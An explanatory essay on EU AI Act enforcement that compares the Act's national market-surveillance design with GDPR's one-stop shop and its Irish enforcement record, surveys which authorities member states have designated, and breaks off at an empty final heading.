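# Will national enforcement of the EU AI Act repeat GDPR's under-enforcement and forum shopping?

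## How the AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and Brussels

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few AI practices, sets strict requirements for uses such as hiring and products such as medical devices, and places separate duties on companies that make large general-purpose models. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive in Brussels, supervises the general-purpose models through its AI Office.

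Critics expect this arrangement to repeat the problems of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, under which big cross-border cases stalled with a few national regulators. Their prediction combines two problems. Under-enforcement means that breaches go uninvestigated, undecided or unpunished often enough that the law deters little. Forum shopping means that a company arranges its affairs so that its preferred regulator handles its case. Either can happen without the other. If all 27 authorities lack staff, breaches go unpunished even if no company has moved. A company may also settle in a country because the regulator there answers quickly and in English, and still be fined there when it breaks the rules. The AI Act's design makes forum shopping harder than it was under GDPR, but does much less about under-enforcement.

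### Product-safety law as the model

The AI Act's drafters borrowed their enforcement system from product safety. European authorities already check goods such as toys and lifts once they are on sale, under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, and the Act extends that regulation to AI. Under *Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an AI system counts as a product, and the provider (the firm that develops the system and sells it under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) both count as operators whom the authorities can pursue.

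Each state must name at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority appoints the independent bodies that test systems before they go on sale, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A market surveillance authority checks systems once they are on the market, and most of this dispute concerns this second kind. One market surveillance authority in each state also serves as the single point of contact for the Commission, the other states and the public.

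According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, national authorities must be independent and impartial, with enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to publish contact details for these authorities, but in June 2026 artificialintelligenceact.eu could find clear designations in only nine states. Every two years, each government must report to the Commission on whether its authorities have enough money and staff. The Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives "for discussion and possible recommendations", and Article 70 provides for no stronger response if an authority lacks resources.

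Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, but it can have a dozen. Regulators that already police medical devices or toys normally also oversee the AI inside those products, and financial supervisors oversee the high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services. For AI in law enforcement, border control and the courts, states must choose either a data protection authority (the independent national regulator that enforces GDPR) or another body that meets equivalent conditions.

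National authorities can require the provider of a high-risk AI system to give them access to its documentation and its training and testing data, remotely if appropriate. A system is high-risk if it is in a use or product that the Act lists for its strictest requirements short of a ban. Authorities can get source code only if they give reasons, need the code to judge whether the system complies, and have already exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Member states write their own penalty rules within common maximum fines, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority.

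Article 88 puts the Commission in sole charge of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task and be built into many different systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that this competence is exclusive and also moves some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order changes, fine a provider up to 3% of turnover or take the model off the market. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, says the Commission prefers to start with technical talks with providers and use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

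The European Artificial Intelligence Board sits between the two levels. It has one representative from each member state, and its job is to advise and coordinate. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists fifteen tasks for the Board, including sharing expertise, issuing opinions and helping to harmonise national practice. None of them lets the Board decide a case or overrule a national authority, and it can support joint investigations only if the authorities involved agree.

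### How a cross-border case proceeds

Two articles govern a dispute over a risky system on sale in several countries. The European Commission's *Article 79* page describes the national stage, and its *Article 81* page describes the EU stage.

1. A market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. Article 79 sets no time limit for this.
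2. If the system fails, the authority orders the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority picks the deadline, up to a maximum of 15 working days, or less if the product law for that sector is stricter. If the breach reaches beyond its borders, it tells the Commission and the other states what it found and what it ordered. The operator must then correct the system everywhere in the EU.
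3. If the operator does not comply, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system on its own national market, or has it withdrawn or recalled, and notifies the Commission and the other states.
4. The other authorities and the Commission have three months from that notification to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must see to it that restrictions follow on their own markets.
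5. If somebody does object, the Commission consults the authority and the operator and decides who is right. It has six months, or 60 days for a banned practice. If it upholds the measure, every state must restrict the system. If it does not, the first state must withdraw its measure.

The Commission's six months run from the original notification, not from the objection, so if an authority objects on the last day of its three months, the Commission has only about three months left to rule. An ordinary dispute should therefore take about seven months from the first order to a ruling that binds all 27 states, provided that the authority that issued the order moves promptly from each step to the next.

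According to a recital in Springlex's online copy of the Act, this procedure applies only to high-risk systems that present a risk, banned systems, and systems that both break the transparency rules and present a risk. Where a product law already has an equivalent procedure, authorities use that one instead.

The procedure in Articles 79 and 81 has no lead authority. Under GDPR's one-stop shop, by contrast, the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads its cross-border cases. Under the AI Act, any national authority with sufficient reason may open a case about a system on its market, wherever the provider has its headquarters, and may restrict that system in its own country without anyone's permission. A provider gains little by moving to a country with a lenient regulator if 26 others can still act.

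It does gain something if the other 26 do nothing. Every deadline in the procedure starts after an authority has evaluated a system and found a problem. Before then, authorities have only a general duty to evaluate, and neither article lets the Commission or a neighbouring state make a slow authority begin. Because there is no lead authority, no single regulator can become the bottleneck, but none has to answer for a case that nobody opened either. A small authority might reasonably hope that a bigger one will do the work.

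### A hiring tool sold from Ireland

Suppose a company in Dublin sells CV-sorting software that employers in Germany and France use to decide whom to interview. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Suppose also that the high-risk rules already apply, and that the software ranks women below equally qualified men because the company trained it on skewed data.

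The Irish, German and French market surveillance authorities may each act. The German authority does not have to send the file to Dublin and wait. It can demand the provider's documentation and training data, and it can investigate how the German employers use the tool, since deployers are operators too. Because discrimination affects fundamental rights, it must also involve the national bodies that protect those rights. If it finds a breach, it can give the Irish company up to 15 working days to fix it, and the fix must cover the company's French customers as well as its German ones.

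If the company refuses, the German authority can take the tool off the German market and notify the other member states and the Commission, which then have three months to object. If none does, the German measure stands, and France, Ireland and the other states must restrict the tool too. If the Irish authority thinks the German authority has misread the law, it can object but cannot take over the case, and the Commission settles the dispute.

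Ireland still matters in practice because a market surveillance authority's remit covers only its own state, so German officials who wanted to search the company's offices would need Irish help. The Act allows joint investigations, coordinated by the AI Office, but only for categories of high-risk system that present a serious risk in two or more states, and an authority can propose one but not require it. An unhelpful Irish regulator could therefore slow a German case without formally controlling it. It is hard to say how much this would matter for software, since most of the evidence can be sent over a network.

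If the Irish company had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, or on one from its corporate group, the AI Office would now supervise the company, and the national authorities would supervise only the employers.

A rejected applicant in Munich has fewer options. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, according to *Article 85*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. She does not have to prove that the tool harmed her. She would most naturally write to a German authority, and if she did not know which, she could start with the *Single Point of Contact* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator.

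But the authority owes her little. It must take the complaint "into account" in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and does not require the authority to investigate her particular case or issue a decision, so her complaint works as a tip-off. The Act separately gives her a right to an explanation of a decision based on a listed high-risk system. The European Commission's *Recital 170* page confirms that other legal remedies stay open to her, so she could still sue the employer for discrimination or complain under GDPR if it mishandled her data. If the German authority files her letter away without acting on it, that is under-enforcement unrelated to the provider's Irish address.

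### Which rules authorities can enforce today

The hiring example is still hypothetical, because the Act's rules apply in stages and the high-risk ones come last. Under the original timetable, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus then postponed the high-risk requirements.

| Rules | Apply from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
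| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | National authorities |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 (Commission's powers from 2 August 2026) | Commission |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | National authorities |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | National authorities |
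| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
| AI in high-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

National authorities enforce the bans and transparency duties, but the AI Office does so for systems under its supervision, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, does so where those institutions are involved (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

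So a German authority that examined the Irish hiring tool in December 2026 could enforce few of the Act's rules against it. The authority could act if the tool broke a ban or interviewed candidates through a chatbot without telling them it was a machine. It could not yet act against the provider over training data, risk management or technical documentation, the areas where a biased CV sorter would normally breach the Act.

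The Digital Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply in December 2027, unless the provider significantly changes their design afterwards. If the Irish company sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Private employers' tools have no such deadline, but this kind of software changes so often that it may lose the exemption fairly soon.

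The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities". Slow preparation by governments has therefore already helped postpone the rules that their authorities will have to enforce.

The enforcement procedures are also new. The bans had been law for eighteen months before Articles 74, 79, 81 and 85 began to apply in August 2026. If an authority had notified a disputed measure on the first day, the Commission would have until February 2027 to rule on it, or until the start of October 2026 if it concerned a banned practice. An empty record at this point would therefore be very weak evidence of how the system will work. Most of the rules that national authorities are supposed to enforce will not apply for another year or more, so any claim that they will fail or cope is a forecast, and the critics base theirs mostly on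 what happened under GDPR.

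## The case that GDPR's failures will recur, and the reply

Critics of the AI Act mostly cite Ireland's enforcement of GDPR. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters there, so under GDPR's one-stop shop, the Irish Data Protection Commission leads the cross-border cases against them. Some parts of its record are a better guide to the AI Act than others, because the one-stop shop caused only some of the problems.

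### How the one-stop shop works

The idea was to spare companies a separate regulator in every country. A company's main establishment, which determines its lead authority, is usually its central administration or the place where it takes its key decisions about personal data, as the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains. A case runs like this:

1. Someone complains, either to the authority at home or directly to the lead authority. A home authority forwards the complaint.
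2. The lead authority investigates the company.
3. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
4. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, votes on the dispute. Its decision binds the lead authority.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision, changed as the EDPB has directed.

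GDPR sets no time limit on the lead authority's investigation, and until that authority shares a draft decision, the other authorities can do little except in urgent cases.

A rejected applicant in Munich might believe that the CV-sorting company in Dublin trained its software on job applications without a legal basis. (If she objected only to how the employer handled her own application, a German authority could deal with the employer directly.) Under GDPR, she complains in Germany, the German authority sends her complaint to Dublin, and both wait for the Irish authority's draft decision. If the draft is too lenient, the German authority can object and the EDPB may overrule Dublin, but the German authority cannot object until a draft arrives. Under the AI Act, the German market surveillance authority could immediately open its own case against the same company.

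### Meta's advertising, 2018 to 2023

On 25 May 2018, the day GDPR began to apply, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on behalf of one Austrian and one Belgian user. Meta had just changed its legal ground for using personal data in advertising from consent to contract, arguing that personalised ads were part of the service users agreed to when they accepted its new terms. Users who refused the terms had to give up their accounts, which noyb called forced consent.

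The Austrian authority passed the Facebook complaint to Dublin on 30 May, and the Irish regulator opened its inquiry on 20 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's final decision (2023). The draft decision took another three years. In October 2021, the National Law Review's *Irish DPC Draft Decision Permits Facebook to Rely on Contractual Necessity* reported that the regulator had accepted Facebook's contractual necessity argument, faulted the company only for explaining itself badly, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million.

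Ten of the 47 authorities consulted objected to the contract argument, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches* (2023). On 5 December 2022 the EDPB sided with them. It told the Irish regulator to find that Meta had no legal basis for the advertising, to order compliance within three months and to raise the fines. The regulator announced its final decisions on 4 January 2023, fining Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram. Its drafts had proposed fines of at most €36 million and €23 million respectively, according to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023).

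The total therefore rose from €59 million at most to €390 million, a little under sevenfold. The complainant, noyb, puts the increase at more than tenfold in *Meta prohibited from use of personal data for advertising* (2023), but it compares the low end of the Facebook draft with both final fines together. noyb also alleges that Meta cleared its approach with the Irish regulator in ten confidential meetings. A more charitable reading is that the regulator took a different view of the law in good faith. 37 of the authorities raised no objection on the point, although that doesn't mean they agreed.

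The EDPB could correct the leniency but not the delay, because nearly three and a half of the four and a half years had passed before any other authority had a draft to object to. Even after the fines, Meta had still not shown later in 2023 that it complied, and at the Norwegian authority's request the EDPB (2023) instructed the Irish authority to ban the processing across the European Economic Area.

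The EDPB had also ordered a fresh investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data. The Irish regulator called this speculative and sued. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025 (The Irish Times, *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board*, 2025) and confirmed that the EDPB can send a national regulator back to investigate. Nobody has a comparable power over a market surveillance authority under the AI Act. Comparisons that treat the one-stop shop purely as a defect tend to miss that it came with a means of overruling a weak regulator. The AI Act's drafters left out both the one-stop shop and the means of overruling.

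### The wider record

Since 2018 the Irish regulator has taken the lead on 1,927 cross-border complaints and closed 79% of them. Two thirds of the complaints reached it through authorities in other countries. In 2025 it closed 208, 43% more than the year before, but it received 315, so the backlog grew by about a hundred. Of the 208 it closed, 163 ended in amicable resolution and six in a decision, according to *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025* (McGinley, Brennan and colleagues, 2026).

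Much of the dispute is about those 163 settlements. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues in *5 years* (2023) that settling complaints against repeat offenders, or over practices that affect many people, breaches the EDPB's own guidelines. The Data Protection Commission replies that a settlement is often the best outcome for the person who complained. Both can be right, depending on the complaint. Of all the complaints the Commission receives, including domestic ones, 42% are about access to one's own data, and most of those arise from another dispute, such as one with an employer or over money. Settling those is sensible, but settling a complaint about how Facebook makes money would do nothing for its other users.

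ICCL also supplied the most quoted figure in this debate, that the EDPB had overruled 75% of Irish decisions in EU-level investigations. It published that figure in May 2023 and lowered it to 67% two weeks later, after the EDPB reclassified one decision (*EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary*, 2023). The count leaves out amicable resolutions and treats a decision as overruled if it went to a binding EDPB ruling. Both percentages rest on very few decisions, as 75% is six out of eight and 67% fits six out of nine. A binding ruling can also leave part of a decision intact, as in the Meta case, where the EDPB upheld the Irish finding on transparency. Even so, ICCL found only one overruled decision from all the other countries combined. Ireland gets the most contested companies, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

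Ireland has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018. The other authorities agreed to its €530 million fine on TikTok in 2025 over transfers of user data to China. That fine made up nearly half of the €1.15 billion imposed by all national authorities that year, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*. By January 2026, however, the Irish state had collected only about €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Irish law forbids collection until the courts have confirmed a fine, and most of the big ones are under appeal.

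The regulator defends its record partly by pointing to those appeals. The Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases* reports that its chairperson, Des Hogan, told an Irish parliamentary committee that large platforms had challenged all but two of its fines and that it faces "very well-resourced legal teams". The Irish High Court gave the regulator some support in June 2026 by upholding its findings against TikTok, though the court put off ruling on the amount of the fine and proposed that the regulator reconsider its other orders. The regulator also points to work that doesn't result in fines. For example, it obtained clearer notices for users before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in the EU in July 2025.

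Ireland is not unusual in how rarely it fines. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates from EDPB statistics that 1.3% of cases across the EU ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, counting both complaints and investigations authorities opened themselves. The rate was 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France, 0.03% in the Netherlands and 6.84% in Slovakia. A low rate of fines does not by itself prove under-enforcement, because a complaint only alleges a breach. noyb's comparison with Spain's 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022 is a poor one for the same reason, since speed cameras record actual breaches. But if most authorities hardly ever fine anyone, including those that lead few big technology cases, the one-stop shop cannot be the main reason, and removing it will not solve the problem.

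The data protection authorities disagree, though they were assessing their own work. In a December 2023 evaluation, their joint body, the EDPB (2023), called the application of GDPR successful and said that the authorities were using their powers "whenever appropriate".

### The deadlines that GDPR is about to get

The EU's legislators have accepted part of the criticism. On 26 November 2025 they adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which lays down common procedures for cross-border GDPR cases. Until now authorities have differed even on which complaints are admissible, according to MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases*, and the regulation sets shared criteria. It also limits normal cross-border procedures to 15 months, with one extension of up to 12 months for the most complex cases, and a new short procedure for simple cases to 12 months, according to heise online's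 *GDPR*. Civil rights advocates call this insufficient.

If those limits had applied to the Facebook inquiry from the day it opened, even the extended deadline would have run out in November 2020, eleven months before news of the draft. The change could therefore matter a good deal, but it will come slowly. According to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*, the regulation covers only cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027, so the 53 cross-border inquiries that Dublin had open at the end of 2025 all fall under the old rules.

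From April 2027, cross-border GDPR investigations will have a time limit, but the AI Act sets none for its evaluations.

### What the critics expect from the AI Act

De Gregorio and Demková (2025) say in *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* that GDPR's one-stop shop produced delays, bottlenecks and forum shopping. They say the AI Act leaves even more to the member states and risks "a patchwork of enforcement practices" that companies can exploit. Zhou (2025), in a Stanford student paper, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, also expects GDPR's problems to return because both laws rely heavily on national authorities, but thinks the AI Office may help with general-purpose models.

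One of the critics' arguments is that governments that were late even in naming their AI Act authorities may not staff them well. But GDPR's harshest critics do not see money as the main problem. ICCL found that the combined budget of Europe's data protection authorities had doubled between 2016 and 2022, to €337.6 million, and that Ireland's was among the five largest. noyb notes that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, and blames a lack of political will. If noyb is right, hiring more inspectors for the AI Act will not be enough.

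Another complaint is that for most uses on the high-risk list, including hiring, the provider itself checks its system against the Act's requirements and declares that it complies. No outside body reviews the system before it goes on sale, so much depends on later checks. But GDPR also leaves companies to judge their own compliance initially, so the AI Act is hardly weaker in this respect, and it at least requires the provider to keep a technical file that an authority can demand.

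People who have spent their careers inspecting lifts and toys will have to decide whether a CV sorter discriminates against women. Writing about a draft of the Act, Hajduk suggested in *AI Act and GDPR* that authorities from different regulatory cultures would interpret it as they would the rules in their old field. He also complained that the draft did not make clear when authorities had to cooperate or what would happen if they did not. The final Act requires inspectors to involve the bodies that protect fundamental rights, but inspectors who do not recognise discrimination will not think to contact them.

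The critics' strongest argument concerns complainants. De Gregorio and Demková point out that GDPR gives individuals explicit routes to complain and go to court, while the AI Act offers fewer remedies. This difference matters because complaints drove so much of GDPR enforcement. By noyb's own count, its litigation led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that EU authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023. noyb has an interest in that number, but even half of it would be remarkable for one small organisation. Under the AI Act, a complaint from a group like noyb would be only a tip-off. Authorities can act without a complaint, as the Irish regulator did with TikTok, but the AI Act depends on them to do so far more often than GDPR did.

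### Which routes to forum shopping remain

Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, says in an article on the group's website that companies know Ireland as the "'go to' jurisdiction for non-enforcement", as noyb quotes him. The evidence that any company moved there for that reason is thin. Facebook chose Dublin for its international headquarters in 2008, ten years before GDPR applied. What the one-stop shop did was turn that old decision into a choice of regulator, which gave Facebook a reason to stay. The AI Act removes this advantage for most systems. (The exception is a provider whose system falls to the AI Office, which could become a bottleneck of its own.)

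Some smaller opportunities for forum shopping remain. A provider that needs a certificate from a notified body, the independent certifier that tests certain systems before sale, can choose a body in any member state. A medical device case shows that such certificates can offer little assurance. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French inspectors stopped the sales in 2010, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices. The case is weaker evidence that manufacturers seek out lenient certifiers, because the company deceived TÜV Rheinland. The AI Act also limits this opportunity. Of the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and a market surveillance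 authority can still act after a system is certified.

A company gains even less by launching first in a lax state. An authority's failure to object does not count as approval, and the German authority can examine the Dublin company's tool once it is sold in Germany. The only real gain is that high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt, so an early sale in one small country could protect the same version across the EU.

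A friendly home regulator would still have some use. If Germany restricted the tool, an Irish objection could delay an EU-wide restriction by about three months, a modest benefit for a company that moved its headquarters there.

The more serious danger is that every authority waits for another to act. Under GDPR, it was at least clear which authority was responsible for Meta. But one willing authority out of 27 is now enough to start a case, and noyb's figures show that data protection authorities differ enormously in how ready they are to fine. Those in Slovakia, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece and Croatia had the highest rates. By ICCL's figures, each of the five had a budget of at most €2.5 million in 2022, while the Dutch and French authorities, which fined least often, had €28.3 million and €24.3 million. Small authorities probably get simpler cases, which makes them look readier to fine than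 they are. But if the AI Act's authorities follow the same pattern, the ones most inclined to open a case against a large provider will be those least able to pay for it.

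## Which national authorities should enforce the Act, and whom governments chose

Despite their record under GDPR, Europe's data protection authorities want to enforce the AI Act too. They first asked in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the law, in Joint Opinion 5/2021 by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The final Act left the choice to governments, so the EDPB asked again in July 2024, in Statement 3/2024. Few governments agreed. According to the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, Luxembourg was the only state in June 2026 planning to make its data protection authority the main AI regulator, and its law was still a draft.

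### The data protection authorities' bid

The EDPB argued in 2024 that its members already knew how AI affects fundamental rights, and that putting them in charge would prevent contradictory decisions under the AI Act and the GDPR, as heise online reported. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already taken action against an AI company. In spring 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks.

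The EDPB's deputy chair, Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou, also cited the authorities' "complete independence". GDPR forbids them to take instructions from anyone, including ministers. Article 70 of the AI Act also requires independence, but defines it much less strictly. The difference matters most when the government uses the AI. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality data in handling childcare benefit claims. An inspectorate under a minister might have found that harder to do. But a regulator independent of ministers can still be lenient. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is independent, and the EDPB still had to overrule it on Meta's advertising.

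Companies would also have fewer regulators to deal with. The Dublin firm that sells CV-sorting software already answers to a data protection authority for the personal data in its training set. If the same authority enforced the AI Act, the firm would not have one regulator telling it to collect data on applicants' ethnic origin to test for bias and another telling it to delete that data. A bank would gain less, because its financial supervisor would be involved anyway.

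Article 74(8) already gives the data protection authorities part of what they want. It covers high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and elections, along with biometric systems used for those purposes. For these systems, a state must appoint either its data protection authority, which is the obvious candidate, or another body that meets the independence conditions in the EU's directive on police use of personal data.

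In Statement 3/2024, the EDPB also suggested that governments put its members in charge of supervising other high-risk uses that process personal data and are likely to affect people's rights, which would include hiring. It suggested making these authorities the single point of contact as well.

Article 74(8) does not cover AI that decides who qualifies for public benefits. This gap is hard to defend, because such AI is high-risk and the state is its user, just as in policing. A government may therefore let a body under its own ministers inspect these systems. The EU's legislators chose differently for the EU's own institutions, where the EDPS is both market surveillance authority and notifying authority, according to a directory kept by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

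### The case for product and sector regulators

The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* argues that no single regulator could enforce the Act, because AI is becoming part of every industry. A central bank can't supervise banks properly without looking at the AI they use, and the same is true of the regulators of 38 product categories, from toys to medical devices. These regulators know how the products fail and whom they can hurt. They are also used to ordering goods off the market, whereas data protection authorities mostly regulate what an organisation does with data.

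This is a good argument for leaving medical AI with medical regulators, and the Act normally does so. It is little help in deciding who should supervise hiring or education software, which has no established product regulator. Labour inspectorates know about workplaces and equality bodies know about discrimination, but neither has much experience of testing software. Whichever body a government chooses for these uses will have to learn part of the job, and a data protection authority arguably has less to learn than most.

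Some experts in Germany raised another objection to choosing data protection authorities. Germany has one in every state as well as a federal one, and the experts told the government that only a federal body could ensure "uniform supervisory density". They proposed the Bundesnetzagentur, and later a separate federal authority for digital matters. Germany's data protection authorities could hardly promise companies a single contact. The objection doesn't apply in countries with one national data protection authority, such as Ireland.

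Governments also want their AI regulator to help the industry grow. Germany's implementing law is called the Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act, and the Bundesnetzagentur now has to promote AI innovation as well as police it, according to Schäfer, in *Bundesnetzagentur*. Early advice can prevent breaches, particularly by small firms without lawyers, but it is harder for the agency to fine a company for a product that the agency helped to develop. noyb made a similar complaint about the Irish regulator's confidential meetings with Meta. A duty to promote innovation could therefore lead a regulator to work too closely with the companies it polices, as critics say has happened under the GDPR.

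Some opponents of putting data protection authorities in charge fear that they would enforce the Act as slowly and leniently as they have enforced GDPR, and the low rate of fines across Europe supports that fear. But product regulators have no record of enforcing fundamental rights in software, so nobody can say whether they would be quicker or tougher.

### What six governments decided

The Act lets states appoint any kind of public entity (Future of Life Institute, *The AI Act*). *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) examined the 14 national designs public in July 2025 and found that governments relied mostly on existing bodies. Some gave their data protection authorities market surveillance work, while others left them out.

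Governments chose telecoms regulators much more often. The Future of Life Institute's June 2026 table lists ten states that have, or expect to have, a telecoms or communications regulator as their main authority or single point of contact. That looks like a compromise. EU telecoms law already requires these regulators to be independent, and they are used to dealing with large technology companies, but they have no particular experience of discrimination. Hungary departed much further from what the EDPB wanted by making a government minister its market surveillance authority, which is difficult to reconcile with Article 70's independence requirement.

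The six countries below show the range. For the three whose laws were unfinished, the status is that of June 2026.

| Country | Main bodies | Relation to ministers | Data protection authority's role | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | AESIA, a specialist AI agency | Agency of the digital ministry | Not the main authority | AESIA set up in 2023; implementing law still a draft |
| Italy | ACN (cybersecurity) for market surveillance, AgID (digital administration) as notifying authority | Both are government agencies | Keeps its GDPR powers | Law in force since 10 October 2025 |
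| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | Federal agency under the economics ministry | Keeps its GDPR powers | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| France | DGCCRF (consumer protection) coordinates several regulators | DGCCRF is part of the economy ministry | The CNIL is one of several regulators | Draft |
| Netherlands | AP (data protection) and RDI (digital infrastructure) coordinate ten authorities | AP is independent; RDI is part of the economics ministry | Joint coordinator | Draft, published April 2026 |
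| Ireland | 15 existing bodies, with a central office planned | A minister is the single point of contact | One of the 15 | Legally designated in 2025 |

In five of the six, the body that leads or coordinates is a minister, part of a ministry or an agency attached to the government. Only the Dutch plan gives an independent data protection authority a share in the coordination, and even there the RDI would be the single point of contact. Very few governments acted on the EDPB's argument about independence beyond the areas where Article 74(8) required them to.

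Spain has the most ambitious design. Under the draft bill, its AI agency, AESIA, would enforce most of the bans, the transparency duties and five of the eight groups of high-risk uses, including hiring, according to CMS. The other three groups include policing, migration and the courts, where Article 74(8) would make it awkward to appoint an agency that, like AESIA, belongs to a ministry. AESIA was operating well before it had a complete law to enforce.

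Italy finished its law sooner and gave its data protection authority, the Garante, a smaller role. In March 2024 the Garante wrote to parliament and the government that it already had the competence and independence the AI Act required. The government still gave market surveillance to the national cybersecurity agency (ACN), with the central bank and the securities and insurance supervisors responsible for finance. The ACN answers to the prime minister. Its expertise is in protecting networks from attack, which helps with some AI risks but is little use in deciding whether a CV-screening tool treats women fairly.

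Germany's data protection authorities campaigned longer for the enforcement role and also lost. Their joint conference had asked for it before the EDPB backed the idea in 2024, and the state authorities later protested that the government's draft law took even the supervision of AI in policing, migration and the courts away from them. The draft addressed Article 74(8) by creating an independent chamber for those areas inside the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency has also been the central body for complaints about breaches of the Act since 29 July 2026, as Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports.

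Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, from a site run by privacy consultants, argues that the German data protection authorities normally matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur for most companies using AI. This is plausible for now because GDPR applies in full and the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet.

France and the Netherlands both want to divide enforcement among existing regulators. Under the French plan, the data protection authority (CNIL) would cover areas including biometric systems and policing, and the consumer protection authority (DGCCRF) would coordinate. The Dutch plan names ten regulators, including the data protection authority (AP), the digital infrastructure authority (RDI) and the two financial supervisors, and each would also act as a notifying authority. Neither plan was law in June 2026, ten months after the deadline.

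### Ireland's fifteen regulators

Ireland has one regulator for GDPR. For the AI Act, the government divided the work among 15 bodies, and in September 2025 it presented Ireland as one of the few states fully ready to enforce the rules, as Euronews (2025) reported. The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment became the single point of contact. A National AI Office was due by 2 August 2026 to coordinate the 15 bodies and take over as the point of contact.

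Dividing enforcement among fifteen authorities removes one cause of Ireland's GDPR record. No single regulator's interpretation of the law will settle every Irish case, as the Data Protection Commission's view of Meta's contracts nearly did, and a backlog at one authority won't hold up the other fourteen. But Europe would have had most of that benefit even if Ireland had appointed only one authority, because regulators in other countries no longer have to wait for Ireland to act.

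The division also creates problems that Ireland did not have under GDPR. Each of the 15 regulators now needs access to people who can examine training data and technical files, and that expertise is expensive. A complaint about a hiring tool may involve employment, equality and personal data, so each regulator can plausibly regard it as another's job. German officials who need help with a search in Dublin must first find the right Irish regulator. The National AI Office could direct them to it, but as a coordinator it may not have the power to make a slow regulator act.

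Spreading the work probably raises the risk of under-enforcement for people in Ireland, unless the central office has more power than its title of coordinator implies. This matters far less to people elsewhere in the EU than the Data Protection Commission's performance did. The ministerial contact point is a separate weakness while it lasts, because the same minister is responsible for attracting the companies that the regulators are supposed to check.

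### How many authorities are ready

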